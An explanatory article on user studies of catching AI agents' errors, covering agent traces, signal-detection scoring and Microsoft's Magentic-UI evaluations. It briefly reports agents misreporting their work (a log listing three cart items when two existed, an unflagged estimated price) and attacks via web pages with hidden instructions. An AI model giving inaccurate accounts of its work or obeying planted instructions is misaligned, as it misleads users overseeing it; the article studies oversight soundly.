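# User studies of how well people catch AI agents' errors

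## What an agent interface shows and when a user can catch an error

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or files. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program that chatbots use to answer questions with text. An agent's task may involve opening a dozen web pages, running a short program and saving a spreadsheet, and can take from a few minutes to a few hours. Coding agents write and edit software. Computer-use agents work through a browser or desktop as a person would, by clicking, typing and reading the screen. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* that commercial versions already change users' files and place orders online.

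Agents make mistakes, and many of their interfaces leave part of the checking to the user. Designers call a system human-in-the-loop when a person can review, approve, correct or take over the agent's work. User studies test whether people catch these mistakes by showing them an agent's work, some of it faulty, and recording which faults they find and what they do next.

Developers have several reasons for relying on the user. In *Magentic-UI*, a paper on the Microsoft research prototype of that name, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) note that agents in 2025 still did worse than people at browsing, software development and research. They also worry that agents may take irreversible actions, and that outsiders may manipulate agents into harmful ones. Better models may reduce these problems, but people will still leave things out of their requests. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant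 Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw people change their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was still working, and they expect user review to stay necessary even as models improve.

### One task and its trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve employees of a large technology firm a question that makes a good running example. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. How much would annual passes save them, compared with daily tickets? The arithmetic is easy. If an adult ticket costs $a$, the older child's ticket $c$, the younger child's ticket $d$ and the passes $P$ in all, the saving is

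$$S = 4\,(2a + c + d) - P.$$

The inputs are hard to get right. Ticket prices vary by day, Washington residents have to tick a box to see the resident price, and in half of the completed attempts the agent could not find a youth price and estimated one. If the estimate of $c$ is off by two dollars, the answer is off by eight, but the final figure does not look odd.

The participants used Magentic-UI, whose display has most of the parts found in other agent interfaces. Together, these parts make up the trace, the record of the agent's work that the interface shows the user.

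| Part of the trace | What the user sees | What it could reveal in the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Proposed steps in plain language, before any work starts | Which website the agent will use for prices |
| Action list | A short text for each click, search or page visit | The point where the agent finds no youth price and estimates one |
| Step summaries | A few lines standing in for a group of actions | That the agent looked up prices, perhaps with no word about the estimate |
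| Live view | The browser while the agent works in it | The residency box, left unticked |
| Screenshots | Still pictures of the browser, taken at regular intervals | The price page, if the agent scrolled far enough |
| Final report | The answer, with a summary of the process | The saving in dollars |

Commercial products vary in how much of an agent's activity they show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 of them, using public documentation and demos. Ten give a detailed list of actions along with the model's visible reasoning. Six give summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use, and twelve offer no monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and describe a trade-off in which too little detail undermines oversight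 and too much overwhelms the user.

Even a full trace has gaps, because the agent writes most of it. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for recording agents' behaviour at the operating-system level, describes an agent that runs a helper script. The log records that the agent ran the script but not which files the script opened. Text in the trace can also be false. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the log listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart in the browser held two, and the participant believed the log.

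### Three moments for catching an error

Before the run, the user can read the plan and rewrite any step, and Magentic-UI does nothing until the user accepts the plan. The family could add that they live in Washington, that they only go at weekends, or that the agent should take its prices from the aquarium's own site. A correction at this stage takes a line of typing, while the same correction an hour later may mean starting the run again. But the plan contains only what the agent is going to try, so nobody could tell from it that the youth price would be missing.

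During the run, the user can watch the live view, pause the agent or take over the browser. The agent may also stop to ask a question, or an action guard may halt it to ask for approval before a risky or irreversible step. A guard would do little for this family, because looking up prices is harmless and wouldn't trigger the guard, so the agent would add the estimated price to the sum without asking. The family would have to notice the error themselves. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had treated them as non-residents. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching.

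Few people want to watch an agent work. Eight of the twelve participants said they would rather leave it running and do something else, largely because it was slow. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who used software agents and found that professional developers treated real-time monitoring as optional for small tasks. Two of the five browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also give the user no easy way to step in once a task has started. Experiments on oversight during a task need an agent that is working while the participant watches. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, for instance, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies.

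After the run, the user has the final report and can go back through the trace or ask the agent follow-up questions. For the aquarium question, this is a good time to find a mistake, since a wrong estimate does no harm until somebody buys a pass. If the agent had bought the passes itself, a review after the run would be too late to prevent the loss. Reviewing afterward also suits people who were busy with other things during the run. Several participants looked only at the result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed unlikely, and an estimated ticket price rarely makes a result seem unlikely.

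### From seeing an error to correcting it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and be able and willing to act. A workable intervention must also exist. To catch an agent's error, a user therefore has to see the evidence, recognise the error, decide to act, and correct it.

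The aquarium task shows how a user can fail at each. A user who never opens the action list may not see that the agent estimated a price, and one who reads that line may not realise that the total includes the estimate four times. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Three participants noticed the estimated youth price, but none of them reached the correct answer. In all, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure.

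Studies measure error-catching at different steps, which is enough to make their numbers differ. In their later experiments, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants a finished task and asked whether the result was correct, which measures recognition. Their aquarium task measured whether the person and agent together reached the right answer, so a user who noticed an error still counted as a failure if the agent could not find the price. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people working with a coding agent from finding evidence of a fault to fixing it. Out of 71 cases of faulty code, participants found evidence of the fault in 35, recognised it as a fault in 30 and fixed it in 26, and any of these counts could be reported as the number of errors caught.

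### How researchers set up the studies

Researchers need to know where the errors are to tell whether a participant missed one. One way to ensure this is to plant the errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. The agent delivered code with a fault they had prepared, so every participant given the same task met the same fault. They acknowledge that short tasks with prepared faults do not capture the scale or uncertainty of real development, and that people may have checked differently from how they normally would.

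The alternative is to collect errors that an agent made by itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on questions with known answers and kept some of the runs that went wrong. These errors are genuine, but the researchers still chose the mix of right and wrong outputs. In their last experiment, half of the outputs were wrong, a far higher share than people would accept from a tool they use every day.

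Most of these studies are small, often with a dozen people, and people differ a great deal in how carefully they check. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under every condition, such as the old display and the new one, so each person can be compared with themselves. But nobody can judge the same run afresh a second time, so each display needs its own tasks, and a display may look good only because its tasks were easy. Careful experimenters therefore counterbalance, rotating displays, tasks and order across participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did so in their last experiment but not in an earlier comparison of three displays, where each display had a fixed set of questions. A between-subjects design avoids the problem by giving each condition to a separate group, but it needs more people.

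Some studies also simulate part of the system by hand. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, people secretly do what the system appears to do. Liang and colleagues had a researcher play the agent while 20 users asked it, through a chat window, to book holiday rentals or buy things online, and told the users at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real agent runs but wrote the summaries and highlights in their new displays by hand. Where the agent's record wrongly marked a requirement as met, they copied the mistake into the display. Simulating parts of a system by hand lets a team test a design before anyone can build it. A finished product would have to generate the summaries automatically and would add its own mistakes, so results from hand-made displays do not directly apply to it.

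### Why more explanation does not by itself improve judgement

Telling users more about what the agent did and why may not help them catch errors, because an explanation can sound right when the answer is wrong. Participants in the display studies who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium example, "find the youth price, add up the tickets, multiply by four" looks reasonable whether the agent found the price or made it up. Extra text adds more reasonable steps and pushes the one bad line further down the page. Feng and colleagues also caution that the displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

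Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured the effect with single answers from a language model, without an agent or a browser. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, four right and four wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Five groups of 25 people saw different amounts of explanation, and everyone earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

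| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their results are slightly more favorable than that. People who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% equalled that of people shown arguments on both sides. But the full reasoning did not help them catch errors, because they accepted wrong answers at the same rate as people who saw no explanation. People shown a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers.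 People shown arguments on both sides caught the most errors, but each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so their lead over the group with no explanation comes to about seven verdicts and could easily shrink in a larger study.

An agent's user has one advantage over these participants. A screenshot or link in the trace can lead to the aquarium's price page, where the user can check the figure without having to judge how convincing the agent's account sounds.

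## How error catching is scored

A user reviews an agent's answer and either accepts or rejects it. The answer is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User rejects the output | User accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. Neither rate means much alone. For example, someone who rejects every output has a perfect hit rate but doesn't help find the errors. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) propose a test of how well people work with AI assistants and warn that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". To counter this, they place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that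 people who reject too freely lose marks.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. They recount that radiologists in the 1940s sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and that researchers later found this was because some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. People who check agents may also differ in how much evidence they need before they report an error.

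### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each output gives the user some amount of evidence that something is wrong. An odd price or an unfamiliar website adds to that evidence. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than right ones, but a right answer can look stranger than a wrong one. A graph of the evidence from many outputs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for wrong outputs further to the right.

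The user rejects an output when the evidence of an error passes a threshold, called the criterion. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs, which are false alarms. Catching more errors with fewer false alarms requires the curves to overlap less, which might come from a better display, more expertise or more careful checking.

Researchers cannot observe the evidence in a user's head, but they can work back to the curves from the two rates. For this they use the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A share p of the curve lies to the left of z(p). So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

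$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A user with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the user's threshold. At c = 0, the user is as likely to miss a wrong output as to reject a right one. A positive c means the user needs more evidence to reject an output and so accepts more of them, and a negative c means the reverse.

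These labels vary between papers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. Swapping the definitions this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c. Comparing criteria across papers therefore requires checking which response counts as a "yes" in each.

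### Two displays with the same accuracy

Suppose a team tests two displays on 20 finished outputs, 10 wrong and 10 right. Users of display A catch 6 of the wrong outputs and reject 1 of the right ones. Users of display B catch 9 and reject 4.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 |
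| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |

Display B has a much higher hit rate only because its users reject outputs more readily. The team could perhaps have got the same result from display A by telling people to be more suspicious. Users of both displays are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, with a d′ of 1.53. This means that a user shown one wrong and one right output side by side would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time.

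The difference matters more in everyday use, where most outputs are right. For example, 20 of 1,000 outputs might be wrong. This example assumes that users judge outputs as they did in the test, although the rarity of errors can change how readily users call an output wrong.

| Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 12 | 18 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 2 |
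| False alarms | 98 | 392 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 11% | 4% |

People using Display B catch six more errors but raise 294 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch. Display B is the better choice only if a missed error does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for payments to suppliers but is unlikely for a list of recipes.

Peh and colleagues give the general rule. If we leave aside the benefits of correct verdicts, and write p for the share of outputs that are wrong, the user should reject an output when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

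$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 when half the outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are wrong. A criterion that suits a laboratory test can therefore lead people to flag far too many correct outputs in ordinary work, and no single value of c is right for every task.

The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of the exam-question experiment by Palod and colleagues. People who saw the model's full reasoning had the same hit rate as people who saw no explanation, 46%, but a lower false-alarm rate, 25% rather than 40%. These group rates give a d′ of 0.57 and a c of 0.39 with the reasoning, and a d′ of 0.16 and a c of 0.19 without it. People who saw the reasoning were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones but also more inclined to accept answers, and the two differences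 cancelled out in the hit rate.

### Perfect scores and small numbers

The formulas break down when a user catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half a verdict to each count:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{wrong outputs} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{right outputs} + 1}.$$

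A user who catches all 10 errors and wrongly rejects 1 output then has a hit rate of 95.5%, a false-alarm rate of 13.6% and a d′ of 2.79.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated thousands of experiments with a known d′ and found that estimates made with the log-linear correction were too low on average. An older rule, which adjusts only rates of 0 or 1, could err in either direction and was usually further off. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to all the data, including rates other than 0 and 1. This would lower d′ for both invented displays from 1.53 to 1.33, so researchers should report whether they applied the correction.

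Even without extreme rates, d′ is unstable when it is calculated from only a few outputs. If users of display A had caught 7 errors instead of 6, their d′ would have been 1.81. Many agent studies give each person fewer than ten outputs to judge. Researchers can pool several people's verdicts, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only when those people have similar sensitivity and criteria. Participants in agent studies range from those who check cursorily to those who check very thoroughly.

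### A shift of criterion in AI overseers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to language models, rather than people, checking other models' work. It gave five models 19 restaurant-choosing tasks, each with several requirements. An assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that failed exactly one requirement, and the overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews fixed and varied the trace, from none to a long account in which the assistant claimed to have verified every requirement.

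With longer traces, the overseers rejected more good work. The researchers had expected that a long trace might instead fool the overseers into missing errors, but it did not, at least while the review that exposed the error was always on screen. When the reviews carried no label showing which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. One model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% with the longest trace, while the rates of two others changed little. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms considerably, but in three of the five models they still rose with the length of the trace.

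The researchers attribute the whole fall in accuracy to the criterion, because d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the evidence that d′ held steady is weak because nearly every error was easy to catch. Of about 285 wrong recommendations at each level of trace, the overseers missed about four with no trace and none with the detailed trace. Two misses at the detailed level would have lowered d′ from 2.66 to about 2.1.

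### What other measures leave out

Most studies report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy mixes sensitivity with criterion, and it depends on how many wrong outputs the researchers put in the test. For the 1,000 outputs above, accuracy would be 89% for users of display A, 61% for users of display B, and 98% for someone who accepted every output without reading it.

Time has a similar weakness, because people who submit the AI's work without reading it finish fastest. Peh and colleagues therefore record candidates' times in their test but leave them out of the score. When a display saves two minutes, it may have helped people find the evidence faster, or it may have led them to stop looking. Separating the times for caught and missed errors helps, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did in their last experiment. But their timer turned red after five minutes, so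 the times partly reflect that deadline.

Confidence is how sure people feel, and it can rise while accuracy stays the same. It is most useful when researchers compare it across correct and incorrect verdicts. Users who feel equally sure of every verdict lack the doubt that might prompt them to recheck the outputs they misjudged or ask a colleague. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the overseer with the most false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it.

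The correction rate, the share of errors that end up fixed, is closest to what users care about. But it does not distinguish people who noticed an error and could not fix it, as happened in the aquarium task, from people who noticed nothing. It also does not measure damage to correct work. A user who rewrites every figure in a spreadsheet may fix all the errors and add new ones, so Peh and colleagues also count how many true statements people change.

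A hit can also be misleading if the user rejects a wrong output for a bad reason. A person might reject the aquarium total because they doubt the correct adult price, and never notice the problem with the youth price. Asking people why they rejected an output distinguishes these hits from those where the user found the actual error.

### What a study of twelve people can show

Having scored two displays, researchers want to know how large the difference is and how far chance could explain it. Many report Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It starts from Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, and shrinks it slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For a study in which the same n people use both displays, *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives the correction as

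$$g = d \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n-1) - 1}\right),$$

which for twelve people means multiplying d by 0.93. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these cutoffs arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the literature and explaining its practical consequences.

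In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve participants each judged four outputs with the old display and four with a new one. They gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (72.9%) with the old display and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one, an effect size (g) of 0.18.

The 95% confidence interval for that effect ran from −0.52 to 0.94. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes effects ranging from the new display making people moderately worse at judging outputs to making them much better. The result is therefore too imprecise to establish the paper's claim of "no meaningful effect" on accuracy. A study would need roughly 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, assuming that people's scores on the two displays are moderately correlated.

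*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of research on how people interpret statistics, found that many readers are too certain that a confidence interval contains the true value. Readers still make fewer mistakes with intervals than when they are told only that a result is "significant" or "not significant".

Signal detection measures do not make up for a sample this small. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with each display, and that the new display's two extra correct verdicts came from a drop in false alarms from two to none. With the log-linear correction, those two verdicts raise the pooled d′ from 1.38 to 2.15. A reader who saw only the d′ values might think the new display had made people much better at finding errors, although they found the same number with both displays.

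### Where the model fits agent work badly

Signal detection theory assumes that every output is already right or wrong before anyone judges it, but agents often deliver work that is partly right. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent was asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and returned five of the six. The participant noticed and decided that five was "probably good enough". This is neither a miss nor a correct acceptance, because the participant noticed the missing recipe but the request was for all of them. Researchers can instead score each recipe or requirement separately, but then they have to decide whether a missing recipe matters as much as one that was wrongly included.

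A trace may also contain too little to settle whether the answer is right, and "not enough information" is then the best reply. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered that option in their second study. They had planned to mark each output as correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "not enough information" was a valid answer for several tasks. One of the researchers decided which tasks these were before the analysis. The team's last experiment allowed only "yes" and "no".

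The way researchers count undecided replies can change the result substantially. Suppose a user sees ten wrong outputs, rejects five, accepts two and cannot decide on three. The hit rate is 50% if the undecided replies count as acceptances, 80% if they count as rejections and 71% if the researchers drop them. Researchers can do better by treating the replies as steps on a scale, from "wrong" through "unsure" to "right". They can then calculate one pair of rates for a strict user, who rejects only what is clearly wrong, and another for a cautious user, who also rejects what is unsure.

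The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Agents' errors may well break this assumption, since some are glaring and others leave no visible sign, which would make the curve for wrong outputs wider. In that case, d′ changes with the user's criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can detect this from verdicts graded on a scale, but not from plain accept-or-reject ones. Many studies already ask for a confidence rating after each verdict, which would supply the grades.

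Signal detection theory fits least well when the user has to search for errors. A listener in a hearing test receives every tone, whereas an agent's user has to decide which screenshots to open and when to stop. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a search in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. A user who would recognise a wrong price at once can still miss it by not opening the page. Participants in the display studies often left some screenshots unopened, or checked the arithmetic, where a mistake would be easy to see, and missed an error elsewhere. d′ is low whether people failed to find the evidence or found it and misread it. The first failure calls for a clearer route to the evidence, and the second for more knowledge of the subject. Records of what people opened, or where they looked, can distinguish the two failures.

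False-alarm rates are harder to calculate when a user watches an agent browse, because the user could stop it at any moment and there is no fixed number of correct steps to divide the false alarms by. Researchers can count each click, page or approval request as one decision, but the rate depends on which they choose. A user who interrupts needlessly three times has a false-alarm rate of 30% over ten approval requests and 1% over 300 clicks.

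## Microsoft's first evaluations of Magentic-UI

Microsoft Research released Magentic-UI in May 2025 as an open-source prototype for studying how people work with agents. The team tested it with a language model standing in for the user and then with twelve people. The simulated user considerably raised the share of correct answers. The people found the system easy to use, but about half of the tasks they completed had a wrong result.

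### How a user can step in

Magentic-UI is a team of agents under a lead agent, the Orchestrator. One agent controls a browser, another writes and runs code, and another reads files. The Orchestrator treats the user as a member of the team, so it can hand the user a step of the plan. Its instructions include a short description of the user that governs when it does this, including a requirement to try the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by testing the system informally, because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

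The user can rewrite steps of the plan or type a request for changes, and the agent needs approval again if it later proposes a new plan. The plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks the team ran, so one step could cover a long series of clicks. The agent also often did more within a step than the description mentioned. For example, a user who approves "find the ticket prices on the aquarium's website" has mostly left the agent to choose which prices to use.

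The user can also message the agent while it works. They can take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors, and then hand control back.

Action guards first apply a fixed rule based on the type of action. Scrolling never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and clicking a button sometimes does, since a button can open a menu or pay for a pizza. For the uncertain cases, a separate language model is used to determine whether the user must approve the proposed action. Users can also require approval for every action.

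The team tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded under the default settings. This is good evidence that the safeguards work together, but it doesn't show that users would refuse a dangerous request. The agent ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords, which limited the damage it could do even if someone approved the wrong action.

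Users can run several tasks in parallel, and a red dot marks any task that needs their input. Mozannar and colleagues consider parallel tasks one of the main ways imperfect agents can be useful, because many agents can each make some progress while the user does something else. They recognise that the main limit is people's ability to supervise all the agents. Users verify finished tasks themselves, with review tools that the team calls "answer verification".

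### A language model in the user's place

For the simulated-user test, the team used GAIA, a set of questions that have short, exact answers and may require browsing, reading files or writing code. One question is what check digit an ID number from a database would have if it were a book's ISBN. The team tested agents powered by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 162 questions.

They then added a second language model and told it to act as a human user. In one version, the simulated user was o4-mini, which is better than GPT-4o at many such tasks. In the other, it was GPT-4o again, but with notes on each question that included a person's plan for solving it. The simulated user could comment on the agent's plan, help when the agent asked, and supply an answer if the agent finished without one.

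| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with notes on the question | 51.9% | 10% |

The percentages correspond to 49, 69 and 84 correct answers. When the agent asked for help, it did so an average of 1.7 times per question with o4-mini and 1.1 times with the user who had notes. Microsoft Research's launch post, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, presents these results as a sign of what "even lightweight human feedback" can achieve.

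The number of requests understates how much help the agent received, because it leaves out the simulated user's comments on plans and the answers it supplied. The simulated user with notes gave the final answer on 18% of the questions, or about 29 of them, while the total gain over the unaided agent was 35 correct answers. The overall scores do not show how much of the gain came from better plans, help along the way or answers from the user. The notes often contained the correct answer. The team adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from revealing the answer, and it revealed the answer in only 6% of the cases where the agent gave the final answer. That figure does not cover the cases where the simulated user gave the final answer.

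This test measures the value of the help that the agent asks for, and cannot show whether a user would notice an error. If the agent read the wrong row of a table and reported that number as its answer, it would have no reason to ask for help, because nothing had blocked its progress. The wrong number would stand, because the simulated user had no tools for checking the web page and its role did not include rejecting a finished answer. Even with the well-informed user, 78 of the 162 questions ended with a wrong answer. Nobody judged the agent's answers during the test, so it provides neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

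Another benchmark, WebGames, shows that Magentic-UI's replanning depends on whether it can tell that it has failed. WebGames consists of 53 browser puzzles that each reveal a password when solved. Magentic-UI made a new plan in 52.9% of these tasks, roughly as often as it failed, because a missing password made the failure obvious. GAIA questions, like most tasks people give an agent, have no password to confirm success.

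Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what human feedback could contribute, because a real user, unlike the simulated one, can intervene without being asked. That would hold for a person who knows as much as the simulated user, answers every request and never turns a correct result into a wrong one. But few people have already written out a working method for a task they hand to an agent, and they may be away when it asks a question. The 51.9% better reflects what a well-informed helper who is always available could contribute.

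In the team's automated tests on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median unsuccessful run took 237 seconds. A slow run could therefore be a reason for users to look more closely, although some failures were quick and some successes were slow.

### Twelve people with three tasks at once

The twelve participants each spent an hour with the system. Ten had used a research agent in the previous 30 days and six had used a computer-use agent, but none had used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice task, they ran three tasks at the same time. The tasks were to order a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site into an alphabetised file, and work out the savings on the aquarium passes. The team chose tasks that needed checking and were likely to make the agent ask for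 input. Participants talked through what they were doing, and afterward filled in questionnaires and did an interview.

One questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, scores a system from 0 to 100 based on responses to ten statements about how easy it is to use. Magentic-UI scored 74.58, somewhat above the usual average of about 68. Nine participants agreed that it was easy to use, and eleven did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five said they would like to use it often.

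Delay was the most common complaint, raised by eight people. Three found the agent's reasoning text too long, and five found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too much. These problems make errors harder to catch, because delay encourages people to do something else while the agent works, and long text makes it harder to find out later what happened. One participant said that after missing a moment in the run, "it's hard for me to go back". But four others found it easy to return to a task, and one of them credited the summaries. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested spoken and visual summaries as an alternative to text-heavy logs.

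Participants disagreed about how often the agent should ask for approval. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. Three were annoyed at having to approve a plan change they had just requested. Four wanted a third choice besides accepting or rejecting an action, so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

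The safeguards also made some people more willing to leave the agent unwatched. One participant felt confident running several tasks in the background because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. The same person trusted aquarium prices from an unofficial site, and may have expected the safeguards to protect against wrong prices as well as risky actions.

### How many results were wrong

The 2025 paper describes errors that participants encountered but does not count them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published counts in 2026, almost certainly from the same sessions. Both papers describe one-hour sessions with twelve people, the same practice task and the same three main tasks, though they word the pizza order slightly differently. Several quotations appear in both under the same participant numbers. The later paper also says that the study informed more than one research project.

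| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one pizza order that failed, the log listed three items but the cart held only two. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. Reading the log carefully would not have revealed the error, but checking the browser panel beside it could have.

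With the tuna recipes, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the page. The resulting file looks fine, and a user would have to visit the recipe site to find out what is missing. The count of five is also lenient, since only one of the ten results was fully correct. Three more attempts gave reasonable lists that left out some recipes, and in another the participant noticed an error and accepted it.

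The most common error in the aquarium task was the estimated youth price. Participants noticed it in three of six attempts and never corrected it. Six attempts are too few to establish how often people notice such an error (the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88%). The failure to correct it is more informative, because it shows that noticing the error was not enough to get it fixed. Similarly, the two people who realised that the agent had treated them as non-residents asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

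Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored the results generously. They accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, and they overlooked broken links if the rest of the answer was right. They also left out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. When a participant changed the request after seeing an answer, the researchers counted the new attempt separately, so the twelve aquarium attempts may have come from fewer than twelve people.

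The study can't show how many errors the participants prevented, because these counts combine the work of person and agent, and no comparison group had the agent work alone. If a participant corrected a bad plan early on, the table shows only a correct result. The study does show that many wrong answers still got through despite plan editing, approvals, a live browser and a full trace, even with users who knew about agents and had agreed to supervise one for an hour.

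The good usability score is compatible with these errors because the questionnaire covers ease and confidence, and someone who has not noticed a wrong total has no reason to give a lower rating. A clear summary can even make a system more pleasant to use while repeating the agent's mistake. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that their features could improve task success and make supervision less work, but their numerical evidence for task success comes from the simulated user. The study with real people supports the narrower claim that users liked being able to edit plans and take control.

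### When users change what counts as correct

Some of the results are hard to score because participants changed their minds. Five extended or altered their request after seeing what was available, for instance by adding dishes from the menu. Three asked for a different format after the agent delivered the one they first requested. Another participant asked for a table comparing several vendors when the restaurant's site caused trouble. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the correct answer to follow these changes, which is fair to the user but means that participants were no longer all doing the same task.

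Other disagreements existed from the start. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Each is a sensible reading of the question, so an agent that chose one without saying so would give an answer that was wrong for two of the three.

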